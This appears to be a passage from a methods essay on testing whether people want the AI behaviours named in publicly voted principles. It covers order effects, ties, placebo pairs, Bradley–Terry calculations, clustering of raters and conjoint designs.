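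*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes a partial remedy. The researchers asked a model which of two responses had more of some feature, or whether they were similar. They swapped the responses and asked again. For each verdict, they kept the lower of its two probabilities, then rescaled the results to add up to one.

Suppose the model sees response A first and gives 0.7 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.2 to "similar". When B is shown first, it gives 0.6 to B, 0.2 to A and 0.2 to "similar". Taking the lower of the two values for each option leaves 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for "similar", which rescale to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The model's strong initial preference for A was mostly a preference for whichever response came first.

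Model judges may also call too few ties, and a tie is the correct rating for every off-target feature of a good pair. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human and model evaluators on multilingual data. When people had marked both responses as containing made-up facts, the model still picked a winner in 87 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for people.

Each clause needs several prompts, and preferably more than one base text (the answer to be edited) per prompt, because an odd phrase in a single base text could decide the result. Half of the base texts should start without the target attribute and half with it.

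Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share *p* of raters choose a response, its lead in liking over the other is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose hedging increases raters' liking by *a*, and the polish a model adds when it rewrites a response increases it by *b*. When the model adds doubt to a flat answer, the hedged version is also the polished one, so it leads by *a* + *b*. When the model removes doubt from a hedged answer, the hedged version is the unpolished original, so it leads by *a* − *b*. The average of the two leads is *a*, because the effect of polish cancels.

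Raters may also react differently to added doubt than to removed doubt, so a gap between the two directions isn't necessarily due to polish. Placebo pairs help the designer tell these explanations apart.

### Order, ties and placebo pairs

The order of two options also affects which one people choose. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint survey, in which respondents compare descriptions that vary in several features at once. Each of the 14,239 respondents in seven countries saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. They chose the first proposal 55.8 percent of the time. This didn't distort the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.

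An order effect of that size matters if a designer always puts the same version first. Suppose 62 percent of raters would choose the hedged answer if order made no difference. With the order effect added on the log-odds scale, about 67 percent would choose it when it came first and 56 percent when it came second. Randomizing the order for each rater brings the average back to just under 62 percent.

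Designers can't correct for order effects by assuming that people favor the first response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters favored the second by 5.1 percent, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *PARIKSHA* repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the responses in reverse order, and people gave the same verdict more than 90 percent of the time.

The order of the pairs also needs shuffling. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents' preference for government over industry regulation was stronger for topics they saw later.

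Raters should be able to say they have no preference, though many will not use the option. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) gave people pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies, including some pairs of the same product. Even with a "no preference" option, most people reported a preference between the identical samples. They did so slightly less often when they rated how much they liked each sample instead of choosing between them.

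The two texts in a placebo pair can't be identical, because raters would notice. The designer can instead pair an original response with a version rewritten twice, as in RATE, so that the attribute is the same in both and the remaining difference comes from rewriting. The judges who see the clause should confirm that neither version follows it better. Raters should get these pairs mixed in with the test pairs, with the same instructions, so that they treat both kinds alike.

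*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers also use placebo pairs in taste tests to find and remove people who avoid the "no preference" option. This seems risky with texts, because someone who prefers the twice-rewritten answer may have noticed a smoother sentence. Removing that person would hide the off-target difference the placebo pair is meant to measure.

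The designer also has to report ties, since very different sets of ratings can produce the same summary figure. Suppose 44 percent of raters choose the hedged answer, 20 percent choose the flat one and 36 percent have no preference. Splitting the ties evenly gives the hedged answer 62 percent, the same figure it would get if 62 percent chose it, 38 percent chose the flat answer and nobody reported a tie. Dropping the ties gives it 69 percent, which overstates how many raters prefer it.

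### "Which do you prefer?" and "which follows the rule better?"

For the chess pair, perhaps 95 percent of people would say that the answer with "probably" follows the clause about confidence better, while only 57 percent would rather receive it. The first figure measures agreement about what the clause means, and someone who thinks the clause is silly can still answer correctly. Only the second measures whether people want the behavior.

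If a pair is clear, people who support the rule and people who oppose it will agree on which response follows it. A designer who asks them that question and records the answers as preferences will therefore find support for almost every rule. The question belongs in the blind check.

Raters who are asked for their preference shouldn't see the clause first. Someone who has just read "the AI should admit uncertainty", and perhaps agreed with it, may feel bound to choose the response that follows it. If the same people are also asked about the clause, the preference question should come first.

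The closest evidence on wording comes from taste tests. *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability* compares three questions: which of two products people prefer, which one is a named brand, and whether the two are the same or different. Each question has its own biases. The "same or different" question would also be useful for texts, because it would show whether raters notice the hedge. If most of them don't, we can learn little about candor from an even split on preference.

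"Which do you prefer?" can mean "which would you like to receive?" or "which should the assistant give to people in general?" The second question is closer to what voters in a consultation endorsed, which was a sentence about how AI should behave, but it also encourages raters to give the answer that sounds responsible. It would be better to ask which response raters would like to receive. With either question, every rater should get the same wording, and the designer should publish it.

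### Why a small difference stands out

A rater who reads the two chess answers side by side sees that they differ only in the word "probably" and chooses between them on that basis, but a user who gets just one of the answers may not notice the word.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) calls these two situations joint evaluation, where people compare options directly, and separate evaluation, where they see each option alone. Preferences can reverse between the two. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) attributes the reversals to differences in how easily people can judge each feature on its own. In one experiment, students said how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and another had 10,000 entries and looked new. Students who saw both offered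 more for the larger one, but students who saw only one offered more if it was the one that looked new. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another figure for comparison, while anyone can recognize a torn cover.

A hedge, like the number of entries, is hard to judge on its own. A reader who sees only "probably in the sixth century" can't easily tell whether the date deserves the hedge or whether another assistant would have left it out. The hedge is easy to notice and judge beside a version that states the date without it.

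This doesn't make the comparison wrong. Sunstein (2018) concludes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that experiments haven't settled whether evaluations are more reliable when people compare options or see only one. Seeing one answer is closer to ordinary use, while comparing two is closer to the deliberate judgment of someone voting on a principle. A designer can have some raters compare the pair and others score one answer each.

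If the hedged answer wins the comparison but scores the same as the other answer when each is rated alone, people probably endorse hedging when they think about it but don't notice it in use. If it wins the comparison but scores lower alone, the two methods disagree, and the designer should report the disagreement instead of choosing the more convenient result.

Forced choices can add to the problem. In *What Catches the Eye?*, Das, Pelia and colleagues (2026) had 65 people choose between pairs of infographics that differed in up to three features. The most visible feature accounted for 58.5 percent of the variation in preference. Das and colleagues suspect the task inflated this figure, because people who have to choose may decide based only on the most noticeable feature. They expect ratings of single images could produce a different ranking of the features.

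Raters may also guess the purpose of the study from a one-word difference. Mummolo and Peterson found that knowing the purpose didn't sway their participants, and that even paying them to respond as the researchers expected had no consistent effect. But the participants may not have been attentive enough to react to the hints, an explanation that *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, attributes to a researcher named Sood. About 39 percent of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed an attention check, although it was a demanding one. Raters who read two nearly identical texts closely enough to find the difference are probably more attentive, so Mummolo and Peterson's result may not apply to them.

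*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the evidence from economics, concludes that good design is normally enough and that researchers can bound the effect where doubts remain. For response pairs, good design would include mixing pairs for several clauses so that no single theme stands out. To bound the effect, the designer could tell some raters that the researchers expect the hedged answer to win and tell others the opposite. If the two groups' choices differ by only two percentage points, raters' wish to please can't explain a much larger lead for one answer.

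### What a forced choice hides

Raters who split evenly may not care which answer they get, or each may care a great deal about reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call the first state indifference and the second conflict. In their model, a person has several priorities, and each priority adds evidence for one option or the other. The total evidence for the first option is *s*⁺, and the total for the second is *s*⁻.

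The person is indifferent if *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ is below a threshold τ₁, because no priority has much to say. The person is in conflict if that sum is large enough but the two totals are too close:

|*s*⁺ − *s*⁻| < τ₂ (*s*⁺ + *s*⁻)

Suppose both thresholds are 0.25, as in one of Flanigan and Si's simulations. One rater's regard for candor adds 0.5 in favor of the hedged answer, and their wish for a definite answer adds 0.4 in favor of the other. The difference of 0.1 is less than 0.25 times the sum of 0.9, or about 0.23, so this rater is in conflict. Another rater, with 0.02 and 0.01, is indifferent. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it predicts a nearly even split for both raters. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry is a special case of their model, in which neither conflict nor indifference affects behavior beyond random noise.

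People do seem to feel conflicted. Flanigan and Si reread 20 interviews in which participants had talked through decisions about who should receive a kidney, and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A pair about how frankly an assistant should discuss a parent's symptoms could also cause real conflict, though a pair about the date of chess would not.

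Flanigan and Si also simulated people who had to choose while undecided. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority and some chose the option most like themselves. When a program assumed ordinary Bradley–Terry choices, its estimates of how much each priority mattered were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. The decisions based on those estimates lost only 0.5 to 2.6 percent of the available value on average, but 17 to 39 percent in the worst single case.

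The program was much more accurate when the simulated people could say they were undecided. At one setting of the thresholds, its error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale that runs up to 2. The error was 0.16 when the simulated people were forced to choose, even when they resolved their indecision without bias, and 0.34 when the program discarded undecided answers. Also asking them to distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed how quickly the program learned.

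These results depend on simulated people who report indecision honestly. Flanigan and Si point out that real people may report indecision to avoid the effort of deciding. Still, a designer loses little by offering an indecision option and keeping every answer. I would offer two versions, "they're equally good" and "I can't decide", because a public body that has to act on the results should know whether people don't mind either way or are torn.

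### A worked calculation

In this example, which uses invented figures, a designer has a model rewrite answers that express no doubt so that they do. In these test pairs, raters prefer the rewrite to the original 62 percent of the time. In the placebo pairs, the model adds the doubt and then removes it, and raters prefer the twice-rewritten text to the original 55 percent of the time. There are no ties, to keep the arithmetic simple.

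The placebo result means that raters like something about the rewriting itself, so the 62 percent overstates how much they like the doubt. Percentages don't subtract neatly, but log-odds do under the Bradley–Terry model:

- Test pairs: ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49
- Placebo pairs: ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20
- Difference: 0.49 − 0.20 = 0.29

Log-odds of 0.29 convert back to a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.29</sup>), or about 0.57. If rewriting had no effect of its own, about 57 percent of ratings would favor the version that expresses doubt.

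The uncertainty comes from both measurements. With *n* independent ratings and a share *p*, the variance of the log-odds is roughly 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)). With 200 ratings of each kind, the variances are 0.0212 and 0.0202. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, √0.0414 ≈ 0.20. The 95 percent interval is 0.29 ± 1.96 × 0.20, or from −0.11 to 0.69. This converts to about 47 to 67 percent, so the designer can't rule out that most people prefer the flat answer. With 1,000 ratings of each kind, the interval narrows to about 53 to 61 percent.

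Treating the 55 percent as a known constant would make the result look significant when it isn't. With 200 test ratings, the interval would run from just over 50 percent to 64 percent. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in a method that food researchers had proposed for comparing a product test with a fixed placebo share. The method produced too many false differences unless that share came from a very large sample. The paper identifies two tests that perform well at ordinary sample sizes.

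The subtraction also assumes that the placebo is as polished as the test rewrite, although the model rewrote the placebo twice and the test text only once. If the second rewrite adds polish, 0.20 is too large a correction. The designer could add a second kind of placebo, a single paraphrase that leaves the attribute unchanged, and see how much the result changes.

The original answer appears in both comparisons and cancels out, so 0.29 is the predicted lead of the first rewrite over the second. Raters could also compare the two rewrites directly, as RATE does with reward model scores. If 57 percent of 200 ratings favored the first rewrite, the interval would be about 50 to 64 percent, narrower than the subtraction gives with 400 ratings. Placebo pairs are still worth some of the ratings because they show how large the effect of rewriting is.

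### Several ratings from one person

The intervals above assume that every rating comes from a different person. Usually each rater judges many pairs, and one person's ratings resemble one another. Das and colleagues give the standard correction. If each person contributes *m* ratings and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

In their study, with 24 evaluations per person and an assumed correlation of 0.05, this comes to about 1.47, so the standard errors should be 47 percent larger. The table applies the formula to the invented example, with each of 50 people giving 20 ratings of each kind.

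| Ratings of each kind | Correlation within a person | Estimated share for the hedged version, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200, all from different people | none | 47% to 67% |
| 1,000, all from different people | none | 53% to 61% |
| 1,000 from 50 people | 0.05 | 51% to 63% |
| 1,000 from 50 people | 0.20 | 47% to 66% |

If ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.20, 1,000 ratings from 50 people give about as much information as 208 ratings from different people. Once each rater has judged a few dozen pairs, adding raters helps much more than collecting more ratings from each one.

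Repeated ratings also have an advantage that the table leaves out. If the same people rate both kinds of pair, someone who loves polished prose will favor the rewrite in both, and subtracting one result from the other removes part of that effect. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* discusses a 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, which found that measuring the same people more than once made estimates more precise without biasing them. The designer can have everyone rate both kinds of pair, then calculate the error with each person, rather than each rating, as the unit. One way is to redraw the sample of raters many times, keeping each person's ratings together, and measure how much the result varies.

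Ratings of the same pair also resemble one another. A thousand ratings spread over five prompts are mostly evidence about those five prompts, so the same calculation should resample the prompts too.

### The "all else equal" objection

Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer the chess answer with "probably". A critic can accept the result and still say it is of little use, because assistants never face this choice. An assistant that admits doubt has to work out which answers are doubtful, and across thousands of answers it will sometimes hedge when it was right. People who accept a hedge with no drawbacks may not want one that has some.

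Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, provide a reason to take this seriously. They compare phone plans. A plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easily better than one at $10.95 and $4.45, because the plans are almost the same apart from one clear advantage. A plan at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte is much harder to judge against either. In their model, two options are easier to compare when the difference in their value is large relative to how dissimilar they are:

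ease of comparison increases with |*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)| / *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *v* is the value of an option and *d* measures how dissimilar the two options are. In the experiments, people who faced the same problem twice were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest.

A minimal pair makes *d* very small, so even a slight preference can produce a lopsided result. The Bradley–Terry formula would turn 90 percent into a lead of about 2.2, more than the 1.5 that the caricature lost for bad writing in the earlier example about cars. This doesn't show that raters care more about the hedge than about good writing, since the lead may be large only because the choice was easy.

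The critic is right about the size of a preference, but a minimal pair can still give evidence of its direction. If raters can have a behavior without giving up anything else and still don't choose it, a trade-off with other qualities can't explain their choice, provided they noticed the behavior. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence against a clause than a passed test is for it. However, even a minimal pair keeps any drawbacks that the behavior itself entails.

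To learn how strongly raters prefer the behavior, the designer can test what they would give up for it. For example, raters could choose between a hedged answer and an unhedged one that includes an extra useful fact or takes ten seconds less to read. Factorial designs do this systematically by varying several attributes at once.

Estimating how much weight raters give a feature won't help if they care about the whole pattern of answers. Flanigan and Si describe someone who wants two people to receive nearly equal shares, with slightly more going to one of them. Asked about each item separately, this person favors the same recipient every time. A program trained on these choices would give that recipient everything, which is close to the worst outcome by the person's own standard. The same could happen with raters who like a single hedge but not constant hedging.

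### When a result is fit to become a preference label

A preference label should come from people who said which response they preferred. The blind judges' verdict can't serve as that label because it shows only which response complies with the principle.

In the invented example, 200 ratings of each kind don't justify a label that favors hedging, since the interval includes an even split. A thousand independent ratings do, but the preference is weak. An all-or-nothing label would hide the roughly 40 percent of raters who would choose the flat answer, so the developer should record the share of raters who prefer each answer, and the ties, as a graded label. The result should also hold within each opinion group.

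A preference share should be used as a label only for the two texts that raters compared. A developer who trains a reward model only on the test pairs, with 62 percent for the rewrite, will teach it to reward the polish as well as the doubt. Including the placebo pairs, with their 55 percent, provides some evidence that part of the preference has nothing to do with doubt. The 57 percent is an estimate for a pair that nobody rated, so it should not be used as a label until raters have compared the two rewrites directly.

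Pairs that developers use to evaluate a model need a clearer result. If raters split 52 to 48, a model that chooses the less popular answer has hardly made a mistake, and counting that choice as an error adds noise to the score. It is better to leave such pairs out of an evaluation, or to keep them as ties and check whether the model has a strong preference where the public has none.

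## Statements that a single pair of responses cannot test

The chess pair works because a single answer can express doubt, a rater can see the doubt, and an editor can add or remove it without changing anything else. Many statements that people vote for fail at least one of these conditions. They may still be good rules, but researchers need another way to find out whether people want the behavior.

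### Behavior that no written response can show

While moderating the 2023 consultation, Huang and colleagues removed "The AI should report illegal activity" and "The AI should be up to date with all current events". They rewrote unsuitable statements where they could, but rewording wouldn't have helped with these two, because their model had no way to report anyone and a new constitution alone could not have kept it up to date. Their ranking covered only the statements left after moderation, so it doesn't show how many participants wanted an AI to report illegal activity.

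A pair of responses can't test whether a chatbot should report a user to the police. Suppose a user admits to insurance fraud, and one of the two responses includes the sentence "I have reported this to the police." Writing that sentence doesn't report anything, and the sentence is false if the chatbot can't contact the police. Raters would be choosing between an answer with a threat and one without.

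Researchers can instead describe two policies and ask people which one they want. For example, a user tells an assistant that he sells stolen bicycles and asks for help with an advertisement. The assistant refuses under both policies, but under one it also alerts the police. The designer can vary how serious the crime is and how certain the assistant can be that it happened. Respondents are still judging a description, as the voters were, but they are all judging the same case. If an assistant can send messages, researchers can also run it in a simulated setting and show raters a record of what it does.

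Researchers can test whether an assistant is up to date by asking it 100 questions about the past week and having people check the answers. Chatbots that search the web can now follow this statement at least in part, so the moderators' reason for removing it no longer applies to them. Few people would say they prefer old news, so it is more useful to ask raters what they would give up for recent information. For example, they could choose between an immediate answer from the model's training data and one that takes 20 seconds because the assistant searches first.

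### Behavior that appears only across several responses

One principle on Anthropic's public list favors the response most in line with "treating everyone equally well". Suppose Maria and John send the assistant identical requests for advice on asking for a raise, and it can give each of them a detailed or a brief answer.

| Maria's answer | John's answer | Equal treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Detailed | Yes |
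| Brief | Brief | Yes |
| Detailed | Brief | No |
| Brief | Detailed | No |

A rater who sees only the two possible answers to Maria can't apply the principle. If John got a detailed answer, equal treatment favors the detailed one for Maria, and if he got a brief answer, it favors the brief one. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority gives equally strong reasons in both directions, as here, no number of such comparisons can show whether a person holds it. The proof assumes that the person gives no special weight to any one way the assistant might treat other users. A real rater might assume that John got a detailed answer and choose the same for Maria, but that choice would look the same as a preference for detailed answers.

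To measure equal treatment, researchers need matched prompts, which are identical except for something about the user that shouldn't matter. Flanigan and Si define equal treatment as the share of matched pairs in which the two outputs correspond:

(1/|*C*|) Σ 1[*F*(*x*′) = *η*(*F*(*x*))]

*C* is the set of matched pairs, *x* and *x*′ are the two prompts in a pair, and *F*(*x*) is the assistant's response to *x*. The function *η* gives the response to *x*′ that would be equivalent to *F*(*x*), such as the same letter with John's name in place of Maria's. The bracket is 1 if the responses correspond and 0 otherwise.

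This definition is too strict for a language model, which rarely writes the same text twice. Instead, judges who don't know the users' names can say which answer is more detailed, or that neither is. The designer should also send some prompts twice under one name, as a control. If the judges notice differences about as often in these pairs as in the pairs with different names, and Maria's answers are more detailed as often as John's, the names probably don't affect detail. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* similarly compared responses to users with different names.

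Matched prompts show how an assistant behaves, but not whether people want it to behave that way. Finding that out requires showing raters both users' answers at once. For example, raters might choose between an assistant that gives Maria and John 100 words each and another that gives one of them 160 words and the other 60.

A single pair of responses also cannot show whether a model follows a conditional rule. Another public principle favors the response that asks for clarification when the assistant doesn't know what the user means or needs. Huang and colleagues tried the remark "The weather is really squirbly today, right?" on two models. The one they had trained on the public constitution asked what "squirbly" meant, and the other said only that it had no definition of the word. Asking fits the principle, but a model that asked for clarification of every remark would have done the same.

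The designer therefore needs some prompts that meet the condition and some that don't. For example, one user asks for a birthday toast for "my brother", and another asks for one for "my brother Tom, who is turning 40 and loves fishing". For each request, raters choose between a finished toast and the question "Is there anything you'd like me to mention?" Suppose 70 percent prefer the question after the vague request and 25 percent prefer it after the detailed one. Then raters want the rule roughly as the voters wrote it. If the figures are 70 and 65 percent, raters like being consulted whether or not the request is vague, and the condition makes little difference.

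Researchers who study refusals already work this way. XSTest, a test set from 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 contrasting prompts that are harmful. A model that refuses everything does well on the harmful prompts and fails the harmless ones. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 prompts of the harmless kind. Both sets are used to score models, but a designer could take prompts of each kind and have people choose between a refusal and an answer.

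Some statements are about effects that take weeks to appear. One public principle favors the response "most likely to promote good mental health". Comforting replies every night might lead someone to stop calling friends. A rater can't see this in one reply, so the best substitute for a pair is a trial in which people use the assistant for several weeks.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomized experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke and what kind of conversation they had. People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than people who had open-ended conversations, but tended to become less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The same kind of conversation can therefore improve one part of "good mental health"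 and worsen another. Heavier users were also lonelier and more dependent, but this is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

Such trials need a comparison group. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), one measure of dependence rose by about 18 percent among people asked to use AI for social and emotional purposes, and a different measure rose by about the same amount among people who used AI as usual. Without the second group, readers could easily attribute every change to the assigned use.

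The trial also has to last long enough for a relationship with the chatbot to form. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that this takes about a week of regular use. Its participants chatted with the companion app Replika for three weeks, and earlier trials lasted three to five weeks.

To test a clause this way, a designer could give half the participants an assistant that suggests contacting a friend when a user seems low, and give the other half the same assistant without that behavior. After four weeks, the designer would compare the two groups' loneliness and dependence, then ask participants whether they would keep the assistant they had. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, measured regret, closeness, and over-reliance. It also measured how often participants used other chatbots, because outside use could obscure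 differences between the groups. Adjusting for outside use did not change the main results.

### Qualities that raters cannot see

In the survey that Chen and colleagues reanalyzed, participants rated the importance of "factual and informative responses" at 88.7 out of 100 on average, second only to helpfulness (89.6) among the seven qualities in the analysis. But readers usually can't observe whether an answer is true and have to infer it from cues such as fluency and confidence. Chen and colleagues found that people who gave a quality high priority favored models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but did not favor responses that scored higher on text measures meant to capture it.

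A pair with one true and one false answer mostly tests which sounds more plausible. Telling raters which answer is false doesn't help much, because nearly everyone will reject it and the designer will learn only that people dislike falsehood.

It is better to have outside checkers measure truthfulness and raters say how much accuracy matters to them. The checkers could give the assistant, say, 500 questions with well-documented answers. If it gets 90 percent right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.6 points. Raters might then choose between an assistant that is right 95 times in 100 and takes 20 seconds to answer, and one that is right 88 times in 100 and takes two seconds. People can reasonably disagree about that choice, and they don't need to spot an error to make it.

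Honesty is easier to test than truthfulness because it depends on what the assistant had reason to believe. In the bridge example, raters who know about the unconfirmed web page can judge whether stating the date without a caveat is honest, even if they don't know when the bridge opened.

A single pair of responses can only partly test the principle that favors the response that "least invades privacy." Raters can see whether a response pries into a user's life or repeats someone's home address, but they can't see what the company does with the conversation afterwards. Checking that would take an auditor with access to the company's records.

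### Statements that are about quality in general

Another principle favors the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible". In the weighted sum from the Bradley–Terry model, the target attribute would then include accuracy, clarity, completeness, tone and anything else that serves the user, leaving nothing to hold constant. If raters prefer one response, the designer can conclude only that they thought it was better, which would be true of any pair. The public list includes similar principles, such as those favoring the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most worthwhile".

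The best substitute is to ask people what a good answer to a particular question would contain. Participants did this for OpenAI's CoVal dataset by writing and rating criteria, with an average of about 15 per prompt according to Hitzig and colleagues. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, or one man having several wives, in rural Senegal. Participants wanted verifiable facts and an assessment of how the practice affects women. Under one criterion, the answer could compare the family to a small enterprise to make the economics clear.

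Any of these criteria could be a target attribute. For example, a designer could write two answers that both explain how several wives' work contributes to a household's income. One would add a sentence comparing the household to a small business, and the other would add a literal restatement of about the same length. Raters' choices would show whether the comparison helps.

The criteria also show how little people agree on what helpfulness means, even when they vote for it. For the same prompt, one criterion is that the response should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. Before using the criteria, the team discarded those that nobody could act on, such as "+1" and "be neutral and take a position on one side", and a designer should do the same.

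The drawback of this method is that each criterion is written for one prompt, and on average fewer than 17 people wrote or rated the criteria for each prompt. A preference for the small-business comparison doesn't show what makes medical advice helpful. Criteria that recur across many prompts, such as citing evidence, are better candidates for a general rule.

### Statements that join several behaviors

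One of the 75 public principles favors the response that provides information "in the most thoughtful, truthful, and honest manner". No participant voted on this phrase, because Huang and colleagues created it after the vote by merging two submitted statements, one about "thoughtful and truthful answers" and the other about helping with information "in an honest manner".

If raters preferred a response that was better in all three respects, nobody could say which one had won them over. The three parts also need different tests:

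- **Thoughtful:** This can go into an ordinary pair. A user asks how to start running again after a knee injury and mentions a race in three weeks. Both answers give the same sound advice, but only one relates it to the race.
- **Truthful:** Outside checkers have to measure this.
- **Honest:** A pair can test this if raters know what evidence the assistant had.

Splitting the phrase would also undo the merger, so that each result applied to words that participants had actually voted on.

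### Statements that rank one behavior above another

Two of the example statements that the organizers supplied in 2023 set conflicting priorities. One would have the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it "prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Neither had enough support across both opinion groups to enter the constitution. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle conflicts between the principles that were included, and they acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input.

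Comparing a response that serves the common good with one that serves the individual gives an ambiguous result. Raters might choose the first because they value the common good more, or because they dislike the second. Researchers can distinguish these reasons by testing four responses: one that serves both, one that serves only the common good, one that serves only the individual, and one that serves neither.

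Suppose a user has a cold and asks whether to go to a friend's wedding tomorrow. All four responses begin with "Colds are most contagious in the first few days." The designer then adds either, both or neither of these sentences:

- **Guests' health:** "One reason to stay home is that a frail guest could catch it."
- **User's wishes:** "One reason to go is that you might regret missing the day."

Raters compare the responses two at a time, which makes six pairs, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns their choices into liking scores. The scores below are invented, and the response with neither sentence is set at zero.

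| | Without the user's wishes | With the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the guests' health** | 0 | 0.4 |
| **With the guests' health** | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The response that mentions only the guests scores 0.4 higher than the one that mentions only the user's wishes, so about 60 percent of raters would choose it. Raters also like a response to mention the user's wishes. That sentence alone raises the score from 0 to 0.4, and the response with both sentences scores highest. These raters put the guests first, but they would prefer an assistant that mentions both to one that always leaves out the user's wishes.

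Now suppose that mentioning the guests adds nothing and mentioning the user's wishes lowers the score by 0.4. The response about the guests would still score 0.4 higher, and 60 percent of raters would still choose it, so a single pair gives the same result in both cases. But these raters don't care whether the assistant mentions the guests. They only dislike the mention of the user's wishes, perhaps because it sounds like pressure to go.

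The table also shows an interaction, meaning that the effect of one sentence depends on whether the other is present. Mentioning the guests adds 0.8 on its own and 0.6 when the response also mentions the user's wishes. To measure this small a difference, the designer needs about 800 independent ratings for each of the two pairs just to bring the 95 percent margin of error down to 0.2.

The designer should calculate scores separately for each opinion group, because the groups disagreed about the two statements in 2023. These sentences also show only what an assistant takes into account, so the designer needs a separate test for whether it should ultimately advise the user to go or stay home.

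### Conjoint designs

A conjoint design extends the four-response grid to more attributes. Each option combines several attributes, and a computer sets each attribute at random. In the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, a proposal for regulating AI could aim at safety or innovation, leave the rules to governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally, which makes eight possible proposals. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The gaps for the other two attributes were about a quarter of that size.

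The 12 points are an estimate of the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed:

AMCE = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *π*(*a*) [*Ȳ*(1, *a*) − *Ȳ*(0, *a*)]

Here *a* is a combination of the other attributes, and *π*(*a*) is how often it occurs in the study. *Ȳ*(1, *a*) is the probability that people choose a response with the target attribute and that combination, averaged over the responses it might compete against. *Ȳ*(0, *a*) is the same probability for a response without the target attribute.

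A designer could use this method to vary whether a response hedges, has headings, greets the user and gives an example, which makes 16 versions for each prompt. Headings would appear as often in hedged responses as in unhedged ones, so a liking for headings wouldn't distort the estimate for hedging. The same ratings would also give estimates for the other three attributes. The method is therefore useful for statements that join several visible behaviors and for finding out which attributes raters would give up to get others, but it doesn't help with qualities that raters can't see.

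However, the extra variation makes each attribute's effect harder to detect. Suppose a hedge raises liking by 0.5, so that 62 percent choose the hedged response in a minimal pair. Now suppose another feature raises liking by 2, and it appears only in the hedged response half the time and only in its competitor the other half. The hedged response wins 92 percent of the time when it has the feature and 18 percent when its competitor does, or 55 percent on average. For the margin of error to be as small as the lead over 50 percent, the designer needs about 60 ratings for the minimal pair and about 330 for the mixed ones. Some pairs will also happen to match on hedging, and their ratings add little information about its effect.

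Interactions require still more data. In a balanced design, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, so measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many ratings. Even with 128,151 choices, Lundgren and Tallberg couldn't establish whether the preference for safety grew by 1.3 points when governments made the rules.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If raters like hedges in answers about medicine and dislike them in answers about cooking, the average effect could be zero. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes a conditional version of the effect that holds some attributes fixed. The designer could calculate this conditional effect for the medical answers alone, but would have fewer ratings to work with.

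The design is also harder to make realistic. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents saw each proposal as a column in a table with three rows, which suits a policy. But raters who saw a table with entries such as "admits doubt: yes" would be voting on descriptions again, as in the original consultation. They need complete responses, so somebody has to write all 16 versions. If a language model writes them, it can add off-target differences to each.

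*From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) uses a version of this method with pictures. An image model drew care robots that varied in four attributes with three options each, which makes 81 possible robots. Across 440 choices, 55 people saw more than 50 different images. All the images came from one base prompt, which should keep them alike apart from the four attributes. A designer could use a shared base text for the same purpose.

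Some combinations will still be strange, such as a refusal with a detailed worked example. If the designer leaves these out, refusals and examples no longer vary independently, and their effects become harder to separate. Lundgren and Tallberg used only three attributes so that respondents could manage the comparison. People who have to read two full responses probably can't compare many more.

### Five questions that decide whether a pair will work

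A designer can sort statements before writing any responses by asking these questions in order.

1. **Does it prescribe only one behavior?** If it joins several, split it and put each part through the other questions. If it ranks two behaviors, write four responses.
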